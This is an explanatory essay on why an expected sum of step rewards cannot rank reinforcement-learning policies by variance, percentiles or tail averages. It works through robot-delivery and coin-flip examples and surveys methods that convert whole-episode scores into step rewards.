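# Why a single scalar reward struggles to express variance, percentiles and other whole-episode objectives in reinforcement learning

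## Episodes, rewards and the expected return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. In the standard version of the problem, the goal is to find the behaviour with the highest average total reward over a run. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's usual textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the mathematics to work in the 1950s by Richard Bellman and others on controlling systems over time. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they call the claim that every goal fits this form the "reward hypothesis". Many goals don't seem to fit at first, such as consistent results from one run to the next, acceptable results on a bad run, or a low peak load within a single run. Whether the standard form can cover them depends on how it combines rewards.

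### A parcel, a corridor and a courtyard

A robot carrying a parcel from a depot to a mail room makes two choices. It first chooses between the corridor, which uses 1 unit of battery, and the courtyard, which is longer and uses 3. Both routes lead to the same hall. The hall is always clear if the robot takes the courtyard, because it arrives after the lunch crowd has gone. If it takes the corridor, the hall is clear 8 times in 10 and crowded otherwise. The robot then chooses whether to drive fast or slowly through the hall to the mail room. Driving fast earns more if the parcel arrives but loses a lot if the robot hits something.

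| Where the robot is | Action | Reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hall | Fast | +12 (7 times in 8) or −12 (once in 8) | 9 |
| Clear hall | Slow | +8 | 8 |
| Crowded hall | Fast | +12 or −12, at even odds | 0 |
| Crowded hall | Slow | +4 | 4 |

The *agent* is the robot's control program, and the *environment* is everything outside it. The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses (depot, clear hall or crowded hall), and the *action* is what it chooses. An *episode* is one run from depot to mail room, which leaves a record of states, actions and rewards. A *step reward* is the single number that follows an action; battery use counts as a negative reward. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses, possibly at random, such as "take the corridor, then go fast if the hall is clear and slow if it is crowded."

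A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history makes no difference to those probabilities. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described, not on the world, so the state must include anything about the past that affects what comes next, such as how worn the robot's tyres are. A *Markov reward* likewise depends only on the current state and action.

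The *return* is the sum of the step rewards in an episode. If the robot takes the corridor (−1) and then delivers fast and safely (+12), the return is 11. In general, writing R₁ for the reward after the first action, R₂ for the next and so on, the return from the start is

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the return is the plain sum. Below 1, each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Tasks that never end need this, because a reward of 1 at every step would otherwise add up to infinity; with discounting it adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes* offers two everyday readings of γ, as an interest rate turned around or as the chance that the agent is still running at the next step. The parcel task ends after two steps, so γ can stay at 1.

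The return varies from episode to episode, because the hall and the driving both involve chance. What the standard problem maximizes is the *expected return*, the average over all the ways an episode can go, weighted by their probabilities:

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], when the agent follows policy π.

### Working backwards from the mail room

One could find the best policy by listing every policy and computing its average return. The parcel task has three states with two actions each, so it has only eight policies. But the number grows quickly with the size of the task. *12.5 Decision Processes* describes a toy grid of 100 squares with four moves in each, which allows about 10⁶⁰ policies.

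The alternative is to start at the end. In the clear hall, fast averages 9 and slow gives 8, so the best the robot can do from there is 9. In the crowded hall, slow wins with 4. Write these two numbers down as the *values* of the two states and forget how they came about. Now step back to the depot:

- Corridor: −1 + (0.8 × 9) + (0.2 × 4) = −1 + 7.2 + 0.8 = 7
- Courtyard: −3 + 9 = 6

The corridor is better, so the best policy is the one quoted above (corridor, fast if clear, slow if crowded), and its expected return is 7. The calculation never involved tracing a whole episode from start to finish.

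The rule behind each line is the *Bellman equation*. For the best achievable value v of a state s, it reads

v(s) = the largest, over actions a, of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) }.

Here r(s, a) is the average immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Replacing the "largest over actions" with the actions of a fixed policy gives the value of that policy. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) writes both versions for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It uses *dynamic programming*, setting the value after the last step to zero and then computing the values for earlier steps one at a time, moving backwards. When there is no last step, the usual method is to pick an arbitrary end point, work backwards from there, and repeat until the values converge.

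The shortcut is valid for two reasons. First, the return is a sum, so it splits into the next reward plus the discounted return after it: G₀ = R₁ + γG₁. Second, averaging the group averages, weighted by how often each group occurs, gives the same result as averaging all the episodes together. The robot's later reward averages 9 in clear halls and 4 in crowded ones, and weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the overall average of 8. So one number per state is enough to pass back. Nothing else about the clear hall can affect the choice at the depot, even if its average of 9 mixes rewards of 12 with an occasional −12.

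Because the return is a sum, rewards already received don't affect which action is best now. A robot standing in the clear hall has already received −1 or −3, depending on its route. That number is the same whether it now drives fast or slowly, so it doesn't change which is better: −1 + 9 is more than −1 + 8, and −3 + 9 is more than −3 + 8. The robot doesn't need to remember how it got there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use the general form of this fact: for the expected discounted return of a Markov reward, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state. In tasks with a fixed end, the best action can also depend on the number of steps left, so the state has to include the time step. With one step to go, an agent should take the largest immediate reward, while earlier it might give some up for more later.

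The computation required for dynamic programming grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, because each added variable multiplies the number of possible states. Bellman named this problem the "curse of dimensionality". Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take the fastest computers thousands of years. In practice, programs approximate the values, often with a neural network, but most still use the same recursion.

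### Judging a single action

A learning agent usually does not know the probabilities that the hand calculation assumed, so it must work out from its episodes which actions were good.

Suppose an agent takes the corridor (−1), reaches a clear hall, moves fast and has a collision (−12), for a return of −13. The corridor and the speed were both the best choices available, and the collision was bad luck, but the return alone does not show this. *Credit assignment*, a problem Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is the task of working out how much each action contributed to a later result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The survey attributes the difficulty to feedback that is late, noisy and largely uninformative about causes,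 which makes it hard to tell whether a good result came from luck or from the agent's actions.

This is easier when the return is a sum, because an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. When judging the decision to drive fast, the agent can drop the −1 for the corridor and use only the *reward-to-go*, which is the sum of rewards from the action onwards.

Policy gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, can ignore the rewards received before an action and keep exactly the same average update. These methods store the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters. After an episode, they nudge the parameters to make each action taken more or less likely, and they scale the nudge by the rewards. Take a robot that currently drives fast in the clear hall with probability 0.6, under a standard one-parameter formula. The unscaled nudge is +0.4 when it drives fast and −0.6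 when it drives slowly, so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Multiplying both nudges by a reward already received, say −1, leaves the average at zero, because that reward was fixed before the choice. Past rewards therefore add noise to the learning signal but no information. Later rewards do not cancel, because they differ between the two actions. If they average 9 after driving fast and 8 after driving slowly, the average nudge is 0.24 × 9 − 0.24 × 8 = 0.24, which makes driving fast more likely.

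Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, proves the general statement in this way, and *Extra Material*, an appendix to OpenAI's online course, proves the same result. Siboni also gives a second proof in which no terms need to cancel. Each reward depends only on the episode up to that moment, so writing the objective as a sum over rewards pairs each reward only with the actions that came before it. In both cases, replacing the full return with the reward-to-go leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic.

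This helps only because the total is split into rewards that arrive at different steps. It makes no difference for the first action in an episode, because every reward comes later, so the choice of the corridor is still credited with the whole −13.

### Spread, percentiles and the bad tail

An average is one way to summarize how returns vary. Here are ten episodes under the best policy for the parcel task, which happen to match the probabilities exactly:

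11, 11, 3, 11, −13, 11, 11, 3, 11, 11

Seven of the ten episodes are fast deliveries through a clear hall, two are slow deliveries through a crowd, and one is a collision. Their returns add up to 70, so the average return is 7, which matches the backward calculation.

The *variance* measures how widely the returns scatter. It is the average squared distance of the returns from their mean. Seven episodes lie 4 above the mean (16 each), two lie 4 below (16 each) and one, the collision, lies 20 below (400). The squares total 544, so the variance over the ten episodes is 54.4. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 7.4 and has the same units as the return. The collision accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance. Because squaring treats distances above and below the mean alike, a policy with rare windfalls can have the same variance as one with rare disasters.

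*Value at risk*, or VaR, is a chosen low percentile of the return. *Return Capping* (2025) defines VaR at level α as the smallest return z for which at least a share α of episodes end at z or below. In order, the ten returns begin −13, 3, 3, 11. Only one episode in ten ends at −13 or below, but three in ten end at 3 or below, so the 20% VaR is 3. It would still be 3 if the collision penalty had been 1,000, because a percentile marks where the bad tail begins and doesn't measure how bad the returns in it are.

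*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, fills that gap by averaging over the tail. The 20% CVaR is the average return of the worst fifth of episodes. Here those are the worst two, so it is (−13 + 3) / 2 = −5. As Marthe and colleagues point out, CVaR is a mean with different weights. The ordinary average gives each of the ten episodes a weight of one tenth, while the 20% CVaR gives the worst two a weight of one half each and the rest zero. When returns tie at the VaR, as the two threes do here, the definition has to count exactly the worst fifth. Averaging every episode at or below the VaR would include both threes and give about −2.3, the average of the worst 30%.

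Some authors use costs instead of rewards, so the worst episodes are in the upper tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) runs each policy for 100 episodes and averages the ten most costly. In its illustration, the mean cost is 10 and the tail average is 100, so if costs are never negative, the other ninety episodes must have cost nothing. The paper considers tail cost together with return because a policy can keep its costs down by no longer doing the task. For example, a robot that stays switched off has a return of 0 in every episode, and therefore a variance of 0.

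People often care about these numbers enough to give up some average for them. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 at even odds. The gamble averages 5.5, but many people would still take the 5. A delivery robot in *12.2 One-Off Decisions*, a companion section of the textbook with the grid, faces a choice closer to the parcel task. It can take a short way past some stairs or a long way round. Without protective pads, the short way averages 80.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the long way 79.2. The long way has a slightly worse worst outcome (0 against 3), but its chance of an accident is 1%, compared with 20% on the short way. Calculated from the example's outcome scores, the 20% CVaR is 3 for the short way and 76 for the long way.

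We can create an exact tie by giving the depot a goods lift that takes the parcel straight to the mail room and always yields a reward of 7.

| | Corridor policy | Goods lift |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 7 | 7 |
| Variance | 54.4 | 0 |
| 20% VaR | 3 | 7 |
| 20% CVaR | −5 | 7 |
| Worst return | −13 | 7 |

Both choices at the depot have a value of 7 in the Bellman equation, so they rank equally. If the lift's value were 6.9, the corridor would be the better choice by this measure, even with its collisions.

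## A score for one episode and a statistic over many episodes

The corridor and the goods lift have the same average return, although the corridor ends in a collision one time in ten. Whether a different reward could favour the lift depends on what "steadier" means, since it can refer to two kinds of objective. An *episode score* is a number computed from the record of a single finished episode, such as the peak or spread of its step rewards. A *statistic over episodes*, such as the variance or a percentile of the return, describes the probability distribution of returns and cannot be computed from one episode's record.

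Two policies for a four-step task, with no discounting, show how far apart the two can be.

| | Level policy | Zigzag policy |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | 5, 5, 5, 5 or 1, 1, 1, 1, at even odds | always 0, 6, 0, 6 |
| Return | 20 or 4 | 12 |
| Average return | 12 | 12 |
| Variance of the steps within an episode | 0 | 9 |
| Variance of the return | 64 | 0 |
| Variance of all steps, pooled over episodes | 4 | 9 |

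A passenger who dislikes jolts would choose the level policy. Someone who has to budget for the total would choose the zigzag.

A Markov reward has trouble expressing the passenger's objective because it depends on one step at a time. A reward of 5 is smooth after another 5 and a jolt after a 1, and the current state may not show which came before. Memory of the episode solves this problem. A reward given at the last step, equal to minus the spread of the recorded rewards, averages 0 for the level policy and −9 for the zigzag, which matches the passenger's ranking. The same memory doesn't help the budgeter, who cares how the return varies across episodes. The record 5, 5, 5, 5 looks the same whether it comes from the level policy, which has a return variance of 64, or from a policy that produces it every time, which has a variance of 0.

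The names in use often hide the difference. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the sum of rewards with an arbitrary function of one run's rewards and maximizes the average of that. One of its examples is the smallest reward in the run, for weakest-link problems. Another is the Sharpe ratio from finance, the mean of the gains divided by their standard deviation. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, also maximize a Sharpe ratio, but they divide the average return by the standard deviation of the return across episodes. Within a run, the zigzag policy has a ratio of 3/3 = 1, and the level policy has no finite ratio because its steps never vary. Across runs, the level policy has a ratio of 12/8 = 1.5, and now it is the zigzag that has none. (Tamar and colleagues assume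 a variance above zero to avoid this.)

The last row of the table is a mixed case. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) defines *reward volatility* as the variance of single-step rewards around the policy's average step reward, with discounting. In the paper's small deterministic example, two policies both have a return variance of 0, but one has a hundred times the volatility of the other. The paper proves that volatility, suitably rescaled, is an upper bound on return variance, so reducing volatility also limits return variance. Reducing return variance does not necessarily limit volatility, since a share price can swing widely during the day and still end where it began. But volatility pools steps from all episodes, so it is also a statistic over episodes. The level policy has a pooled variance of 4 even though its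 reward never changes within a run.

Scoring each episode and then averaging can give a different result from pooling the episodes and then scoring them. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, show that the order makes no difference for the standard objective, a weighted sum over the time spent in each state, but it does for many other objectives. Suppose a robot should explore two rooms, and each morning it tosses a coin and spends the whole day in one of them. Pooled over many days, its coverage is even, but it never sees both rooms in one day. Mutti and colleagues argue that a trader who will run a strategy only once should care about the single run. Their bound on the loss from optimizing the pooled version instead shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so it is weakest when there is only one.

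### A coin flip between two steady policies

Suppose someone claims to have a reward that ranks policies by variance, with lower variance better. The reward can be as elaborate as its designer likes, and at each step it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Adding it up gives some number g(τ) for each complete episode τ, and the average for a policy π is

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) g(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. The designer fixes g in advance, so the policy affects J only through the probabilities.

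Take one policy that always returns 0 and another that always returns 10. A third policy flips a fair coin before the first step and follows one of these two to the end. Under the coin flip, the probability of any episode is the average of its probabilities under the two steady policies. Therefore

J(coin flip) = ½ J(always 0) + ½ J(always 10).

Both steady policies have variance 0, so a reward that ranks policies by variance must give them the same J. The coin flip's J is the average of those two equal values, so it must be the same too. But the coin flip's returns are 0 and 10, each 5 away from the mean, so its variance is 25. Therefore no reward can rank these three policies by variance.

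The reward still fails if "always 0" and "always 10" are allowed to score differently. The coin flip must score strictly below both, but its expected score is the average of theirs, and an average cannot be lower than both of the numbers that go into it.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, trace the difficulty to the formula Var(W) = E[W²] − (E[W])², where W is the return. The average squared return, E[W²], is linear in the probabilities, so the coin flip's value of 50 is halfway between the steady policies' values of 0 and 100. The squared average return, (E[W])², is also 0 and 100 for the steady policies, but it is 25 for the coin flip because squaring the average is not linear. The coin flip's variance is therefore 50 − 25 = 25.

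A score for each episode can capture variance only if it uses each policy's own mean return. Suppose the score is minus the squared distance between the episode's return and a fixed mean of 5. The coin flip correctly averages −25, but so do "always 0" and "always 10", which have zero variance. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2021) describes the same obstacle for the variance of single-step rewards. The penalized reward contains the average return of the agent's current policy, so it changes whenever the policy changes. Standard methods assume a fixed reward function, so methods for variance have to work around this.

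In practice people usually want a high mean as well as a low variance, and an objective that trades one off against the other has the same problem. Let the objective be the mean minus 0.1 times the variance. The coin flip between 0 and 10 then has a value of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, the same as a sure 2.5. Now suppose each is replaced by a sure 10 with probability one half. Under any J of the form above, the two would still be tied, because both values would change in the same way. Under the mean-variance objective, however, the value rises to about 4.8 for the sure 2.5 and about 5.6 for the coin flip.

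The argument assumes that the agent may randomize. Mannor and Tsitsiklis allow policies to use random numbers from earlier steps, so one coin toss at the start can decide which policy the agent follows for the whole episode. If the two steady policies differ only in their first action, the agent only needs to randomize that action. Another of their examples shows that an agent that cannot randomize may have to accept a lower average reward. One action always yields 0, and the other averages 1 with a variance of 1. If the variance may not exceed ½, an agent that cannot randomize has to choose the action that yields 0. An agent that takes the risky action with probability ¼ averages 0.25, with a variance of about 0.44.

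A ban would not fully solve the problem either. Suppose a third first action leads to a return of 0 or 10, with the environment making each equally likely. A designer could subtract 25 whenever the agent takes that action, but only after working out the variance separately and entering it by hand. If g depends only on the rewards received, even that is impossible, because the environment randomizes the return as the coin did.

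### Tail averages, percentiles and fixed thresholds

The mixing test applies to any objective. Take two policies and mix each of them half-and-half with the same third policy. This halves the difference between their J values and cannot change its sign, so an objective that reverses the order is not the average of any episode score. (Utility theory calls the corresponding requirement on preferences the independence axiom.)

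Here the test compares a sure 4 with a coin flip between 0 and 12, and the third policy is a sure 12.

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean of the worst half | 30th percentile | Chance of a return below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Coin flip | 0 or 12, at even odds | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Sure 4, mixed with sure 12 | 4 or 12, at even odds | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Coin flip, mixed with sure 12 | 0 (one time in four) or 12 | 6 | 12 | 25% |

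The sure 4 has a higher mean over the worst half of episodes (the CVaR at 50%) than the coin flip, 4 against 0. After mixing, the order reverses to 4 against 6, because the zeros that filled the coin flip's worst half now fill only half of it, and 12s fill the rest. The sure 4's worst half still consists entirely of 4s. The 30th percentile also reverses, from 4 against 0 to 4 against 12, because zeros now make up only a quarter of the coin flip's episodes and the percentile lands on a 12.

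Mixing doesn't change which policy has the lower chance of a return below 3. The chance is 0% for the sure 4 and 50% for the coin flip before mixing, and 0% and 25% after. With a threshold of 5, the coin flip is better both before mixing, at 50% against 100%, and after, at 25% against 50%. Mixing preserves the order because this chance is the average of an episode score that equals 1 if the return is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) lists the probability of beating a threshold among the *expected utilities*, which are averages of a fixed function of the return. It also lists the average squared distance from a fixed target. Variance instead uses squared distance from the mean, which changes with the policy. Unlike a threshold, a percentile also changes with the policy,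 because it is the return below which a fixed share of episodes fall.

The objective "make late deliveries as rare as possible" can be written as the average of a score for each episode, but "deliver on time in at least half of all episodes, and beyond that it doesn't matter" can't. Under the second objective, a robot that is always on time ties with one that is on time half the time. Their average scores can only be equal if an on-time delivery scores the same as a late one, and then a robot that is always late ties with them too, even though it breaks the rule. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) uses a requirement of this type to distinguish two of the seventeen ways of stating objectives that it compares. One averages a function of single episodes, and the other applies any function to the whole distribution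 over episodes. The latter can express every ranking of policies that the former can, as well as rankings that the former can't, such as the one given by the half-of-all-episodes rule.

### Counting several runs as one episode

A defender of scalar reward can answer that nothing fixes the length of an episode. If the objective concerns many runs, let one long episode consist of several runs and attach the reward to the whole. For variance, two runs are enough. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the identity

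Var(X) = ½ E[(X − X*)²],

where X* is an independent copy of X, in this case the return of a second run under the same policy. The level policy returns 20 or 4. Half of all pairs match and score 0. The other half differ by 16 and score ½ × 256 = 128, so the average is 64, the variance in the table. A reward of minus this score, paid after the second run, therefore ranks policies by variance.

This is correct and doesn't contradict the proof. If the agent flips a fresh coin before each run to choose between "always 0" and "always 10", the possible pairs are (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (10, 10), and the average score is 25. To get a half-and-half mixture of "0 twice" and "10 twice" instead, the agent would have to flip the coin once and use the result for both runs.

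An agent that always matches its second return to its first avoids the penalty altogether. It scores 0, although the return of either run still has a variance of 25. The identity holds only if nothing carries over from one run to the next, either in the agent's memory or in the environment. Two deliveries on the same crowded day, for example, will have similar returns and understate the variance across days. The requirement that the agent keep no memory between runs also rules out the usual solution method, dynamic programming on the doubled episode. Because the penalty depends on both returns, that method would store a separate value for each combination of current state and first return, and would use the first return to choose actions in the second run.

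Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) develop the several-runs idea in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* under the name *set reinforcement learning*. The agent samples n independent runs, and one function scores the whole set. They reserve the name for objectives that no single-episode score can reproduce for every policy. This excludes the average of the n returns, which reduces to the ordinary objective, but includes the half squared difference, by the coin-flip argument. They want variety rather than steadiness, so they multiply the average return of a set by a measure of how much its members differ, to keep training from collapsing onto a few strategies. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) lets later runs depend on earlier ones. That may suit an agent retrying a task, but it would break the variance identity, which requires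 independent runs.

The runs also share one score, which makes credit assignment harder. When the level policy returns 20 in one run and 4 in the other, the pair scores −128, and neither run alone accounts for that score. A run's effect on the score depends on the run it is paired with. If a policy returns 20 three times in four and 4 otherwise, a run that returns 20 is paired with one that returns 4 a quarter of the time, so its pairs average −32. If the policy returns 20 only one time in four, the pairs containing a run of 20 average −96. In the update rule that Hamid and colleagues use, every action in every run of the set receives the same signal, the set's score minus the average score. *Poly-EPO* (2026) does the same with sets of answers that a language model gives to one prompt. Other methods, which both papers discuss, give each run its own signal by comparing the set's score with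 and without that run. Even then, the reward-to-go shortcut doesn't help within a run, because the score arrives only after all the runs are over.

No fixed number of runs is enough for the mean of the worst half. If a policy returns 0 with probability p and 12 otherwise, the average of any score based on n runs is a polynomial in p. The mean of the worst half is 0 for every p from ½ to 1, so all those policies must tie and the polynomial must be constant over that range. A polynomial that is constant over a range is constant everywhere, so "always 12" would tie with "always 0". The 30th percentile fails for the same reason, because it is 0 for every p from 0.3 upwards. Using more runs only brings the average score closer to the true value. With two runs, the natural score is the lower of the two returns, which averages 3 for a coin flip between 0 and 12, although the true mean of the worst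 half is 0. With 100 runs, the mean of the 50 lowest returns still averages about 0.5.

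## Turning a whole-episode score into step rewards

A designer can convert an episode score into ordinary rewards, as with the passenger's penalty for uneven steps, and use standard methods to maximize the average score. The designer has to decide when to give the rewards and how much of the past the state must include so that each reward depends only on the current state and action.

### Paying at the end, or paying the change

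The simplest scheme gives no reward until the last step, then gives the whole score. Cui and Yu (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective* that researchers already treat Go and chess this way. In a board game the final position shows who won, but calculating the passenger's penalty requires a memory of the earlier steps. The agent also gets no feedback until the episode ends, which makes learning harder when episodes are long.

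The other scheme pays at every step. After each step, it computes the score as if the episode had just ended, and pays the amount by which that step changed it. If fₜ is the score after t steps, the reward for step t is fₜ − fₜ₋₁. When these rewards add up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

(f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_T − f_T₋₁) = f_T − f₀

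The starting value f₀ is a fixed number, usually 0, and doesn't affect which policy is best.

Suppose the score is the variance of the step values within an episode, and the values are 4, 6 and 8.

| Step value | Count | Sum | Sum of squares | Variance so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 52 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 18 | 116 | 8/3 | 5/3 |

In the last row, the variance is 116/3 − 36 = 8/3 (the mean square minus the squared mean), which equals the sum of the three rewards. A designer who wants a smooth ride reverses the signs and gives rewards of 0, −1 and −5/3.

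The 8 gets a reward of 5/3 here because it follows a 4 and a 6. After two 8s, its reward would be 0. After a 2 and a 14, its reward would be −12, because it would lower the variance from 36 to 24. The robot may be in the same place and take the same action in all three cases, so no Markov reward on the original states can assign these different values. The reward is Markov only if the state also includes the count, the sum and the sum of squares. The order of the steps also affects the individual rewards, but not their total. The values 4, 8 and 6 get rewards of 0, 4 and −4/3, which again add up to 8/3.

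*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* generalizes the second scheme and proves that it also works when the environment is random. The new rewards add up to the original score in every episode, so the average total reward equals the average score for any policy. Standard methods then apply with all their convergence guarantees. The implementation is a thin layer of code between the environment and an unmodified learning program.

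The running score can be undefined early in an episode. For example, a Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation, which is zero after one step. Any finite placeholder works, because it cancels when the step rewards are summed, unless the episode ends at that step.

### How much the state has to remember

The amount of memory needed depends on the score. The table draws on that paper and on *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which lists similar running summaries.

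| Score of one episode | What the state has to carry |
|---|---|
| Largest (or smallest) step value | The largest (or smallest) value so far |
| Range of step values | The largest and the smallest so far |
| Highest running total at any point | The gap between the highest total and the current one |
| Mean | Count and sum |
| Variance, or mean divided by standard deviation | Count, sum and sum of squares |
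| k-th largest value | The k largest values so far |
| Exact median or other percentile | The sorted list of all values, or a histogram |

If the score depends only on the return, it is enough to add the reward accumulated so far to the state, and if the score is an exponential function of the return, even that is unnecessary. When no compact summary of the past rewards exists, the state has to include every reward, so it grows with the length of the episode.

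Percentiles are harder to turn into step rewards. Suppose a program assigns jobs to machines, and the score is the 95th percentile of the jobs' delays, meaning the shortest delay that at least 95% of jobs do not exceed. After three jobs with delays of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, the percentile is 30. If 17 more jobs follow without any delay, it becomes the 19th shortest of 20 delays, which is 20. If 37 follow instead, it becomes the 38th shortest of 40, which is 10. Any of the three original delays could still be the final score, so the program has to remember all of them. Tang and colleagues leave the median out of their framework because a program can't compute it exactly in one pass with a fixed amount of memory.

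The problem is easier if the number of jobs is known in advance. With 1,000 jobs, the 95th percentile is the 51st longest delay, so a list of the 51 longest is enough. If delays come in whole minutes and never exceed an hour, a histogram with 61 counters also works, for any number of jobs.

But 100 jobs can fill those 61 counters in more than 10⁴⁴ ways, and exact dynamic programming would need a separate value for every combination of counter readings and original state. The longest delay so far has only 61 possible values. Variance falls between the two. If step values are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the sum and the sum of squares after 100 steps have at most about 10 million combinations. A neural network can take the counters or sums as inputs instead of using a table, but it has to learn how they affect the value. Tang and colleagues also mention algorithms that track a percentile approximately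 in much less memory.

There is a numerical trap in the variance row as well. When the sums are large, the variance is a small difference between two large numbers, and rounding errors can swamp it. Tang and colleagues give an alternative that stores the count n, the mean m and the variance v. When a new value x arrives, the variance changes by

[n(x − m)² − (n + 1)v] / (n + 1)²

For the 8 in the example, n = 2, m = 5 and v = 1, so the change is (18 − 3)/9 = 5/3. This is the reward for that step.

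### Discounting spoils the sum

The intermediate scores cancel only if every change counts in full. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step rewards for 4, 6 and 8 add up to 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5/3 = 2.25, which is less than the true variance of about 2.67. The step rewards for 4, 8 and 6 add up to 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 4/3 = 2.52. The two episodes have the same variance, but the agent would no longer treat them as equal. Because later changes count for less, an agent that is penalized for variance can gain by delaying the values that increase it.

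Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, discusses this problem for an agent that edits summaries of the shape of data. The simplest remedy in that setting is to give the whole score as a reward at the end of the episode. If all episodes have the same length, discounting shrinks every score by the same factor and preserves their ranking. If lengths vary, a penalty counts for less the later it arrives, so the agent may prolong the episode to delay it.

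Nasrin suggests giving intermediate feedback through a *potential-based shaping* reward, which discounts the new score before subtracting the old one: γfₜ − fₜ₋₁. For 4, 6 and 8 this gives 0, 0.9 and 1.4, and for 4, 8 and 6 it gives 0, 3.6 and −1.6. The discounted total is 1.944 in both cases, which is 8/3 × 0.9³. The total no longer depends on the order of the steps, but it still depends on the length of the episode. Under standard conditions, adding this reward leaves the best policies unchanged. If every episode ends, a designer can also avoid the problem by setting γ to 1.

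### Changing the recursion instead of the reward

Cui and Yu leave both the rewards and the state alone and change the Bellman equation. To maximize the smallest reward in an episode, they take the smaller of the next reward and the discounted value of what follows, instead of adding the two:

value = min(reward, γ × best value from the next state)

Their main application is routing in a communication network, where the slowest link on a path limits the speed of the whole path. Replacing min with max gives the largest reward. With γ below 1, the objective is the discounted peak rather than the plain peak. At γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 10 beats a reward of 11 one step later, because the 11 counts as 9.9.

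Cui and Yu prove that the values converge if the new operation never magnifies the difference between two future values. To guarantee the best policy, they also require that the environment is deterministic and that improving the rest of an episode never makes the whole episode worse.

Tang and colleagues extend the idea to scores that need several numbers. For the variance, their value function predicts the count, sum and sum of squares of the rewards still to come, then computes the variance from them. They present leaving the state unchanged as an advantage, but it means the agent judges each choice by the rest of the episode and can't take into account what has already happened. This can do harm when the score is a variance, but not when it is a minimum or maximum in a deterministic environment.

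Suppose the goal is to minimize variance over the whole episode. The first step value is 4, and the agent then chooses between (8, 8) and (4, 5). The remainder (8, 8) has a variance of 0, and (4, 5) has a variance of 0.25. But the whole episode (4, 8, 8) has a variance of about 3.6, against about 0.2 for (4, 4, 5), so an agent that minimizes the variance of the remaining steps makes the wrong choice. The optimality equation in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* assumes a policy that is best from every state, and none exists in this example. Rewarding each step with the change in the whole-episode score avoids the mistake because the enlarged state records the initial 4.

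### When the environment is random

The average of a maximum is generally not the maximum of the averages. Suppose the first reward is always 4, and the agent then chooses between a sure 6 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 at even odds. The sure choice has a peak reward of 6. The gamble's peak is 4 half the time and 10 otherwise, so it averages 7, and the gamble is better if the aim is a high average peak. But the gamble pays 5 on average. The maximum of the averages is therefore 5 for the gamble and 6 for the sure choice, so the sure choice is better by that measure.

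The modified Bellman equation makes the second comparison here, because it replaces the gamble with its average of 5 before taking the maximum with the first reward. Cui and Yu acknowledge this. In random environments, their values still converge to a unique answer, but it may not be the average score, and the resulting policy may not be the best one. In general, the method optimizes a nested quantity that alternates step by step between averaging and taking the minimum or maximum.

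*Tackling Decision Processes* tests this on a two-step problem where the aim is a high average minimum reward. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise.

| First reward | Average minimum with the sure 0 | Average minimum with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

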